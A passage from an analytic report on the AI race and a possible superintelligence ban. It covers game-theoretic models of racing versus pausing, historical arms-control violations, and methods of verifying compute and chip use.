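| Holds back, as does its rival | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Races, as does its rival | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
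| Holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first step is to count the dangers of haste, including AI takeover, misuse, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to machines. The second is to account for doubts that the winner would dominate. A lead of one or two generations of AI may not be enough, and rivals could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres. The third is to count the benefits of working together, such as joint safety research and less risk of war.

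Only the order of the payoffs matters, and the first step doesn't change it. Racing remains the better choice until the second step makes it no better than mutual restraint, and the third makes it worse. The argument therefore depends on a smaller prize and on real gains from cooperation, which are harder to establish than the danger. It would be simpler if the first step also reduced the payoff for racing alone, because a lone racer can also lose control of its AI. The argument leaves open what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

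The American research organisation RAND, where two mathematicians devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, has produced a model in which either game is possible. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries choose between steady and accelerated development. The first to finish gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe. A country that stays steady while its rival accelerates finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

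(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and in a trust dilemma, which the RAND researchers call a coordination game, if c is larger. Suppose x is 0.3, so that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. Racing is then tempting if the shared cost is less than a fifth of the difference between coming first and second.

However large c is, a country in this model will accelerate if it expects its rival to, because the damage will happen either way and holding back would only reduce its chance of winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts from a similar premise and concludes, more bleakly, that a higher risk does not deter racing, because the cost of a catastrophe cancels out of each racer's calculation when everyone bears it equally. This holds for a country deciding whether to move before a rival that it expects to move anyway. It doesn't settle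 whether two countries would race if each could count on the other to stay out, as a ban is supposed to let them do.

### How bad would losing control have to be?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe has to be before holding back pays. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence. Their model has two states, a front-runner and a laggard, each of which either races or pauses. It uses five quantities:

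- The capability gap, Δ, is the front-runner's lead. At zero the two are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control, C, is the harm that an uncontrolled superintelligence does to each state.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how far luck can outweigh a lead.
- The safety level, s, is the chance that a state's superintelligence stays under control if that state wins. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

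The researchers chose the 15% risk from racing based on surveys of experts. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10% or more.

A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W. If the state's own safety level is s and its rival's is t, its expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [t(1 − W) − (1 − t)C].

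The first bracket covers the case where the state wins, either safely or disastrously. The second covers the case where the rival wins, which may also end in disaster for both.

If both states race or both pause, the front-runner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% when the rivals are equal. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(b), where b = 0.15/σ.

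For equal rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.2, b is 0.75, so a state that races alone wins 68% of the time. Racing alone raises its chance of a safe win from 50% to 57.7%, but also creates a 10.2% chance of catastrophe. It stops being worthwhile when a catastrophe is about 0.76 times as bad as a safe win is good.

If the rival is already racing, a state that pauses reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 10.2%, because it might still win and would do so safely. But its own chance of a safe win falls from 42.5% to 32.1%. Pausing is worthwhile only if C is above about 2.2, the ratio of the 10.4-point drop in its chance of a safe win to the 4.8-point drop in the chance of catastrophe.

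When W = 1, a safe loss is worth zero, so C measures how many times worse it is to go from defeat to catastrophe than from victory to defeat. At C = 1, a government would find the two changes equally bad. At C = 2.2, it would consider going from life under a rival's supremacy to losing control of AI altogether more than twice as bad as going from its own supremacy to life under a rival's. Anyone who expects lost control to mean human extinction should probably put C far above 2.2.

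The payoffs for three values of C show how the game changes.

| Outcome for one state | C = 0.5 | C = 1.5 | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| It pauses alone | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Both race | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Its best choice | Race | Do what the rival does | Pause |

The general thresholds follow from the same comparisons. If P is a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, it pauses in response to a pause when

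C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−b)] × (1 − P) − 1,

and it pauses in response to a race when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × [exp(b) − 1] × (1 − P) − 1.

In both formulas, s is the safety level of a state that races, and equals 0.85. Both thresholds fall if the winner's advantage is smaller. With W = 0.7, they are about 0.2 and 1.2.

Less uncertainty raises both thresholds. At σ = 0.1, a lone racer wins 82% of the time, and the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. The second rises so steeply because pausing while a rival races now lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 12.3%, but cuts the state's chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 18.2%.

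Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both countries race. This world includes the prisoner's dilemma and equal rivals below the lower threshold. In Trust, which lies between the two thresholds, it is stable for both to pause or for both to race. In Safe Harmony, which lies above the higher threshold, each pauses whatever the other does.

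The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one rival is ahead of the other. Suppose the leader would win 80% of the time if both made the same choice, with σ = 0.2 and W = 1 as before. Once C is above about 0.3, the leader will pause whatever the laggard does, since it will probably win anyway and has little reason to risk a catastrophe. The laggard will race against a pausing leader until C reaches about 1.8, so between those values the leader pauses and the laggard races.

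### A pause that somebody still wins

A leader that pauses in this model still expects to win. If both states pause, one of them goes on to build superintelligence safely and gets the whole winner's advantage. The "pause" is therefore closer to careful development than to a ban, under which nobody would build it. Abraham and colleagues similarly assume in their basic model that exactly one country always finishes.

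A real ban would be more tempting to break, because the cheat would have no competitor. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a catastrophe −C, and two equal rivals value the present situation at 0.5. A country that breaks the ban alone is certain to finish first, with an 85% chance of a safe win and a 15% chance of catastrophe, so cheating is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Keeping the ban is better only if C is above about 2.3, roughly three times the original model's threshold of 0.76. The leader would also have more reason to refuse the ban, because it would be giving up a likely victory.

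*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes this kind of ban. If neither side builds, nothing changes. If one builds, it either wins or loses control. The game turns from a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma when the chance of losing control is higher than

gain from winning / (gain from winning + loss from catastrophe),

with both measured from the present situation. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough.

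The post replies to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building a superintelligence is the same act as using it. In his view, a country that complied with a ban could not retaliate if its rival secretly built one, so deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". On the post's formula, that is correct only if the harm of a catastrophe is no greater than the benefit of winning, which few people would accept. One reader objected, however, that rulers don't weigh harms as a philosopher would. A leader who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing may see a personal gain large enough to justify great risk.

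Ash's argument is stronger on what happens once a rival has started. In the LessWrong model, a second country doesn't add to the danger by joining the race, so it should always join. Safe Harmony is possible only if the second racer does add to the danger, for instance if a losing country's AI could also escape control. For equal rivals under a real ban, the best realistic case is therefore a trust dilemma, and the ban will fail if either side becomes convinced that the other is cheating.

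The result also depends on how dangerous racing is. In Roussel and colleagues' model, moving faster raises the risk, so a racer must accept a 15% chance of disaster to get its head start. If the same head start carried a 1% risk, the model's lower threshold would be about 25 instead of 0.76. Two governments could therefore agree on how bad a catastrophe would be and still make opposite choices because one trusted its engineers more.

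Whether a country would rather keep a ban also depends on how bad it considers defeat compared with catastrophe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) presents a model that treats the two as equally bad, but concedes that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. Treating defeat as less bad could make cheating more attractive when the risk of catastrophe is low, because losing a race would be less terrible. But being cheated would also be less terrible, which makes it easier to trust a rival.

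Finally, the states in Roussel and colleagues' model choose only once, and neither can defect covertly by racing while pretending to pause. This also means that neither can discover a violation and respond, whereas real governments can change course whenever they learn something.

Abraham and colleagues study repeated choices in a second version of their model, in which general intelligence may arrive in any round. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. The threat works best when the technology seems far away, because both countries then expect many more rounds of ordinary benefits from steady development. If the technology may arrive in the next round, a country that cheats could win before the punishment matters. A later RAND paper, Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that build up over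 time, which could give rivals a reason to cooperate on stopping the technology's spread.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the end of the race to be the most dangerous part. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes his argument that arms control would be unstable in the early phase around superintelligence because "breakout" is too easy. Breakout means breaking a ban and getting so far ahead that others can't respond in time. If he is right, two countries could keep a ban for years while superintelligence seemed distant, then break the ban as soon as superintelligence came within reach.

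### When one side is less afraid

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C and suggest that later work relax this assumption. Their formulas already show what happens if each state knows how worried the other is. The outcomes below are for equal rivals with σ = 0.2 and W = 1.

| | Rival's C = 0.5 | Rival's C = 1.5 | Rival's C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own C = 0.5** | Both race | Both race | It races, rival pauses |
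| **Own C = 1.5** | Both race | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| **Own C = 3** | It pauses, rival races | Both pause | Both pause |

Whether two countries keep a ban depends on how much the less worried one fears losing control of AI. A very worried state will pause whatever its rival does, so a moderately worried rival can trust it and pause too. But a state with little fear of losing control will race even if its rival pauses. A moderately worried rival will then race as well, although it would have preferred that both pause.

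If the states have to guess whether their rival will pause, they need some confidence in each other even when both are moderately worried. At C = 1, a state should pause only if it thinks there is at least a 70% chance that its rival will. The threshold falls to about 30% at C = 1.5 and only 6% at C = 2. If both states grew more afraid of losing control, each would therefore need to know less about the other.

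Roussel and colleagues believe this fear is growing. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. They also cite the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries recognised catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence that more people worry about AI, but C depends on whether the people who would order a secret project fear losing control more than they fear losing to a rival. President Trump's talk of winning a race suggests a low C. Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control in a speech, but we don't know from this how he would weigh it against an American victory.

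Governments also have reasons to misstate their fears. A government that secretly intends to race wants its rival to think it is terrified of superintelligence, because a moderately worried rival would then pause. It can give speeches and sign agreements as easily as a sincere government can, so these can't reassure a suspicious rival much.

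## How did earlier bans on weapons and technologies fare?

Governments have signed bans before without trusting one another, and some cheated. The table covers six sets of rules and lists the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) twice because Iraq and North Korea broke it with very different results.

| Ban | Who cheated | How long it stayed hidden | How others found out | What the cheat gained |
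|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles limits on German arms (1919) | The German army | A few years | Newspapers | A head start on rearming |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | The Soviet Union | More than 15 years, at full scale | Defectors | New germ strains, with no known use in war |
| NPT (1968) | Iraq | About ten years | A lost war, then a defector | Nothing lasting |
| NPT (1968) | North Korea | Months, once inspections began | Inspectors' samples, then intelligence | Nuclear weapons |
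| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Syria and Russia | Until they used the weapons | Victims and samples | Means of terror and assassination |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | Factories in eastern China | About five years | Air monitoring | Cheaper foam |
| Chinese rules on editing embryos (2003) | He Jiankui | Under two years | A trial registry and a journalist | Notoriety and prison |

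The table can include only discovered violations. If others remain secret, violations stay hidden for longer on average than the ones listed here. But the table also makes bans look worse than they are, because it leaves out the many states that signed the same treaties and complied.

### Violations that others knew about

The victors of the First World War limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Their inspectors worked inside Germany until early 1927. Coe and Vaynman (2019) report in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the British, who were inclined to be lenient, and the French, who were stricter, both thought this supervision worked. But from the mid-1920s the German army trained pilots at Lipetsk, and later tank crews near Kazan, both in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors could not go. An AI ban would have the same weakness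 if a country could use chips in a state outside the treaty.

In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian reported on an aircraft factory near Moscow that the German army had backed, and on shipments of Soviet munitions to Germany. In the German parliament days later, the politician Philipp Scheidemann denounced the army's dealings with the Soviets. The inspectors still left the next month. In March 1935 Hitler announced an air force and conscription. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy 35% the size of Britain's.

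The secret schools had trained only a few hundred airmen, and most of the rearmament came after 1933. But cheating gave Germany a core of trained people and tested designs, so it could expand quickly once it began rearming openly. A country under an AI ban could likewise keep a research team together and its plans up to date without training any forbidden models.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but admitted inspectors only in 1992. Within months the inspectors found that the plutonium did not match North Korea's account of how it had been produced. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme, but it collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

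North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The article adds that no country has managed to make nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. That is a considerable achievement for the inspectors, but North Korea got round the treaty by building up plutonium and expertise as a member and then leaving. The MIRI draft treaty has an exit clause similar to the Nonproliferation Treaty's.

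In both cases other governments had warning but did too little. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, regards this as typical, arguing that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Fear explains these two cases at least as well, since Britain and France dreaded another war and North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul. Anyone enforcing an AI ban against a great power would have similar reasons to hesitate.

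### Secrets kept for years

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union began a massive expansion of its programme when it signed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and plants that worked on weapons under civilian cover. Many of these belonged to Biopreparat, supposedly a pharmaceutical organisation. The Federation cites one estimate of more than 40,000 workers, including 9,000 scientists.

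Western governments had clues. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. But it was 1989 before the first senior defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American and British intelligence had thought. Many people had kept the secret for years, which is a reason for caution about relying on whistleblowers to expose a secret AI project.

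Suspicion may have helped to drive the Soviet programme. In the late 1960s the American government ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret bioweapons programme. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, whose book the Federation of American Scientists summarises, think this may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the United States had never given up its own weapons. The Soviet Union had itself falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons since 1949, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Bill Joy took the American renunciation as his model for relinquishment, but the United States' main rival apparently didn't believe in it. Soviet leaders may have thought they were in a trust dilemma in which the United States had already defected.

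It is hard to see what the Soviet Union gained from its secret biological weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Soviet scientists used genetic engineering to try to make germs more useful for military purposes than natural strains. As far as anyone knows, the Soviet Union never used the results in a war, and the programme's best-documented victims were Soviet citizens in Sverdlovsk. A weapon that the government denied having could do little to deter anyone, and the United States could have answered a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

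Nobody outside Russia can be sure all this work has ended. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* describes considerable uncertainty about what Russia has dismantled, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas think it may have kept parts of an offensive programme. If so, some of the cheating that began in the 1970s remains undiscovered.

Iraq also secretly worked on a nuclear bomb throughout the 1980s, while international inspectors visited other sites that it had declared. According to Coe and Vaynman, it had come very close to building one by the time it lost the Gulf War in 1991. It then hid parts of its nuclear programme, and most of its biological one, from the UN inspectors sent to dismantle them. The hidden parts came to light only in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. So Iraq's failure owed a good deal to its decision to invade Kuwait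 and to luck.

### Cheats who left traces

The Montreal Protocol had ended almost all production of CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone, by 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, a chemist at the American government's atmospheric agency, and his colleagues reported in Nature that emissions of the gas had risen by about 25%, or 13,000 tonnes a year, since 2012. They had noticed that the amount in the air was falling more slowly than it should have.

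A year later, another team, led by Matthew Rigby, used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency had also found Chinese firms that admitted using the gas to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The authorities cracked down, and by 2019 annual global emissions were roughly 18,000 tonnes below their recent peak.

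The CFC-11 case is the closest to a success on the list. But CFC-11 emissions enter air that scientists sample all over the world, and even so there were too few sensors to locate the rest of the increase. The Chinese government also had little reason to damage its reputation to protect a few foam makers. A government that had ordered the violation itself would have cooperated far less.

Using chemical weapons also reveals them. By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, under international inspection. Undeclared weapons were harder to find. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the convention's inspectorate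 held the Syrian government responsible. Inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration for years but had been unable to prove what was missing.

Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed its stockpile of chemical weapons. Less than six months later, the former spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet design. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. Syria's chemical attacks terrified civilians in rebel-held towns, but they also led to American missile strikes in 2017 and 2018. Both governments denied responsibility. Neither gained anything that changed the balance of power, which helps to explain why the Chemical Weapons Convention survived their violations.

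Chinese guidelines forbade researchers to start a pregnancy with embryos they had altered. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, nevertheless recruited couples using a forged ethics certificate and edited embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV. He wanted people to know what he had done. In November 2018 a journalist at MIT Technology Review found details of the trial in a public registry, and He Jiankui confirmed the birth of twin girls. A third child was born in 2019.

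Some foreign scientists had known about his work for months without reporting him. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Nobody has shown that his edits protect the children. His case suggests that a ban works better against people who want scientific credit, since they have to disclose their work to get it. A company would likewise have to reveal a forbidden AI to sell it, but a government could use one in secret.

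### Why states refuse inspectors

Inspectors with enough access could have found most of what these governments hid. States rarely grant that access, even though an arms race costs both sides so much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is because inspectors may learn more than whether a state is cheating, and a rival could use the extra knowledge against it.

In their model, state B can try to arm in secret while state A watches. Each attempt costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. If it succeeds, everyone knows, because B uses its new strength to demand concessions. S is the value that a deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and A can offer up to that much as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapon than if A had caught and punished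 it. If we leave out the discount on future payoffs, B has no reason to cheat in secret when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain, less the cost. Suppose S is 4, G is 10 and k is 0.3. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, A needs only an 8% chance of detecting a failed one. If the chance of success is 30%, A needs a 54% chance of detection, and if it is 40%, A needs 88%. Monitoring therefore has to be much better for a technology that a cheat can finish quickly.

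If A can't learn enough by spying, B has to let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection had no side effects, some level of it would always be enough, however tempting cheating was. But the more B reveals, the better A would do in a war or an arms race, until A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. B will not open up that far, so no deal is possible if reassuring A takes more openness than B can safely allow.

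The main example is Iraq after 1995. It had suspended its banned programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspections, above all at the presidential palaces and the Special Security Office. Saddam lived in the palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office was responsible for both guarding him and concealing weapons programmes. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

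American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as evidence of guilt. In 2002 their intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely by assumption, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Iraq had hidden things so well in the past that the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them. In 2003 the United States invaded to end programmes that no longer existed. A country under an AI ban could run the same risk if it kept inspectors out of a military data centre for ordinary reasons.

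States have had more success limiting weapons when they could check compliance from a distance. In the 1920s and early 1930s the great powers agreed to limit large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in a yard that spies could watch. They failed to limit aircraft, because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Inspections might have solved that problem, but the British Admiralty feared inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to help defend it.

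Better technology and careful design can make an arms agreement workable. Coe and Vaynman argue that American and Soviet negotiators failed to freeze missile numbers in 1964 but succeeded in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which ended in 1972, because satellites had improved in the meantime. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned mobile missiles that satellites could easily miss, so it needed inspectors. The United States first proposed letting them go anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept this on its own territory, and the final treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one production plant, for example, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the site was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

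### When the forbidden thing looks like a permitted one

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe sought to explain why some technologies are much harder to control than others. They judged 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry weapons, on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on the size and appearance of the equipment, how differently military and civilian versions are developed and deployed, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets an inspector might see.

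| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: limits, with a mix of checks | Warships and aircraft: limits, checked by spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: limits, with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones and satellites: no limits on building them |

They call the bottom right-hand corner the dead zone, because states there need intrusive inspections but can't tolerate them. Space weapons moved into it. In the 1960s American intelligence could easily tell a scientific satellite from a weapon, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspections. But by the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle counted as a weapon. The Reagan administration told Congress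 in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that inspections would disclose too much.

Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few other uses, so inspections reveal little about anything else. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from West Germany's civilian nuclear plants. They accepted inspections anyway, partly because proof that they were not building a bomb gave the Soviet Union less reason to attack.

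Vaynman and Volpe reclassified a technology when it changed, as space technology did, so their 24 technologies produced 29 cases. They found strong support for their theory in 23 cases and moderate support in one. In the other five, they could not separate the effect of technology from other causes. They scored the cases themselves, and some classifications are debatable. Modern chemistry and modern biology get the same scores, since each has few military uses, is widely used in the civilian economy, and has military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. Yet they put biology in the dead zone and chemistry outside it. The chemical convention has intrusive inspections, while the biological one has none. Vaynman and Volpe note that the chemical industry pressed for limits on the inspections to protect its trade secrets. If chemical companies could accept inspections, widespread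 civilian use does not by itself make a ban fail.

### How much did the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieve?

Counting the countries that kept a treaty doesn't show how many would have behaved the same way without it. Some governments joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) because they had no interest in nuclear weapons. Others wanted them but gave in to pressure, or joined under one leader and regretted it under the next. All of them had reason to claim they had never wanted nuclear weapons. Of 13 statistical studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*.

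The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get round the problem in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in each year, from data such as its rivalries and capabilities. They then paired country-years that looked very similar, but where one country was a member and the other was not. If the pairing works, a difference in behaviour within the pairs is due to the treaty, not to the kind of country that joins it.

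Among countries at high risk of seeking the bomb, a non-member had an estimated 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member. If those risks stayed constant for ten years, about 50% of these non-members and 11% of these members would start pursuing them.

This is the best statistical evidence that a ban on a technology can restrain the countries most tempted to break it, though it falls short of proof. Fuhrmann and Lupu could match countries only on things they could measure, and a government that secretly wants a bomb hides the evidence. CSIS reports that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. But there have been few nuclear programmes, and historians still argue about when some of them began, so a handful of new discoveries could change the estimates. Treaty members also have more reason than non-members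 to conceal their work, so if any programmes remain undiscovered, the treaty probably looks more effective than it was.

Statistical estimates of the NPT's effect can't separate the prohibition from the benefits that accompanied it. Members get help with civilian nuclear technology, and many of those most able to build a bomb had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. An AI ban without comparable benefits might achieve less.

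### Where AI fits

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They expect military AI to look much like civilian AI, because any sign of its purpose will lie deep in the code. They also expect armed forces and businesses to use it so widely that anyone who inspected an algorithm could learn about many other weapons and products. They therefore predict that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

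Their evidence is weaker for this claim than for their account of missiles or satellites. They left out technologies that only make weapons work better, and would probably have left out AI for that reason. They also studied agreements that restrict a military technology but not its civilian counterparts. A ban on superintelligence would apply to everyone, so inspectors would not have to tell an army's model from a company's.

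Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the years between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. An army could not then have hidden its vehicles among ordinary lorries, but the economy would have had to do without lorries. The MIRI draft would also sacrifice some civilian benefits, though fewer, by forbidding large training runs whatever their purpose, with a few exceptions.

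Inspectors would still have to tell forbidden training from permitted work. Frontier training needs thousands of chips, which makes the hardware far easier to find than a biological laboratory. But many of the same chips can also run existing models for customers, and their owner can quickly switch them to training. Inspections would also carry a severe risk of exposing other secrets. A data centre may hold private records, military work and the weights of a model that cost billions to develop, and an inspector who copied those weights would have stolen the finished product. An AI treaty would need something like the sensor at the missile plant, a way to show that chips were not doing forbidden training without revealing what they were doing.

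Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison for AI hardware, because enriched uranium and advanced chips both come from a few large, expensive plants. But a stolen model, unlike a stolen bomb, can be copied as many times as there are chips to run it. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power a cheat needs, whereas a bomb always requires some minimum amount of fissile material. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, while an AI ban would require the leading countries to give up the most.

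The treaties on germ weapons and poison gas had an advantage that an AI ban would lack, because armies had other weapons that worked better. Wind can blow gas back at the soldiers who release it, and a disease can spread to the attacker's own population. The foam makers who used CFC-11 also had legal substitutes. A frontier model has no obvious substitute, and it could earn money and write software for its owners as soon as they had trained it. The small gains from Soviet germ weapons are therefore a poor guide to what someone who broke an AI ban could expect to gain.

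The other violations also left opponents time to react. Eight years passed between the Manchester Guardian's reports and the announcement of Hitler's air force, though Britain and France used that time poorly. The ozone layer survived a few extra years of CFC-11. Even the full-scale Soviet programme came to light in time for other countries to demand its closure. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with technologies such as AI, rather than whether they possess them, because misuse is easier to observe. They concede that other states could then respond only after the harm had occurred. That delay may be acceptable for a drone or a cyberattack, but if supporters of a ban are right about superintelligence, nobody would be left to respond.

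## Could a secret AI project be found?

Governments can respond to a secret AI project only if they find it, and its chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), are likely to be the easiest part to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into three tasks. Inspectors have to make sure that nobody misuses the chips they already monitor, that newly made chips go only to monitored sites, and that no large group of existing chips stays hidden. The paper covers only whether each task is technically possible, not whether governments would agree to it. Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, who work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as better methods let developers do more with less computing power.

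### Chips that inspectors already watch

Under a ban, owners of large data centres would have to declare them, and inspectors would check that nobody was using the chips to train a forbidden model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six largely independent ways to do this. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do, devices on the cables between chips could intercept the data they exchange, and sensors could measure the power they draw. The other three methods rely on whistleblowers, staff who agree to interviews, and intelligence officers.

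*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could check a data centre for violations. The data centre would keep a register of every job its chips run. Inspectors would repeat a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust and check that the results match. They would then add up the time the verified jobs took and work out whether the remaining time was enough for a violation.

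Inspectors would have to account for chip use very accurately. Ten thousand H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could account for 99% of that time, the other 72,000 chip-hours would still be enough for about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming each chip manages 5 × 10^14 operations a second. Over eight months, the unexplained time would be enough for more than 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft treaty forbids training.

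A cruder method avoids most of this bookkeeping. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions in text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the owner's code, so they would learn fewer secrets.

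Most of the equipment for the more sophisticated checks does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the chip-based and sensor-based checks until researchers solve a long list of problems, but that whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. Scher and Thiergart also think most methods need years of research, but they point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors can already count chips and install cameras.

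As a last resort, the owner can switch the chips off and inspectors can check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable, so they think the task is solvable however low the compute threshold is. They are probably right about the engineering, but a country that had to shut down its best data centres because inspectors were not satisfied might leave the treaty instead.

### Chips leaving the factory

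New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. Besides TSMC and ASML, the supply chain depends on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the three producers of the high-bandwidth memory that frontier AI chips need. Inspectors could count chips at each stage, from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. The authorities could halt production at any plant whose output they could not track. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips would be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many smaller sites.

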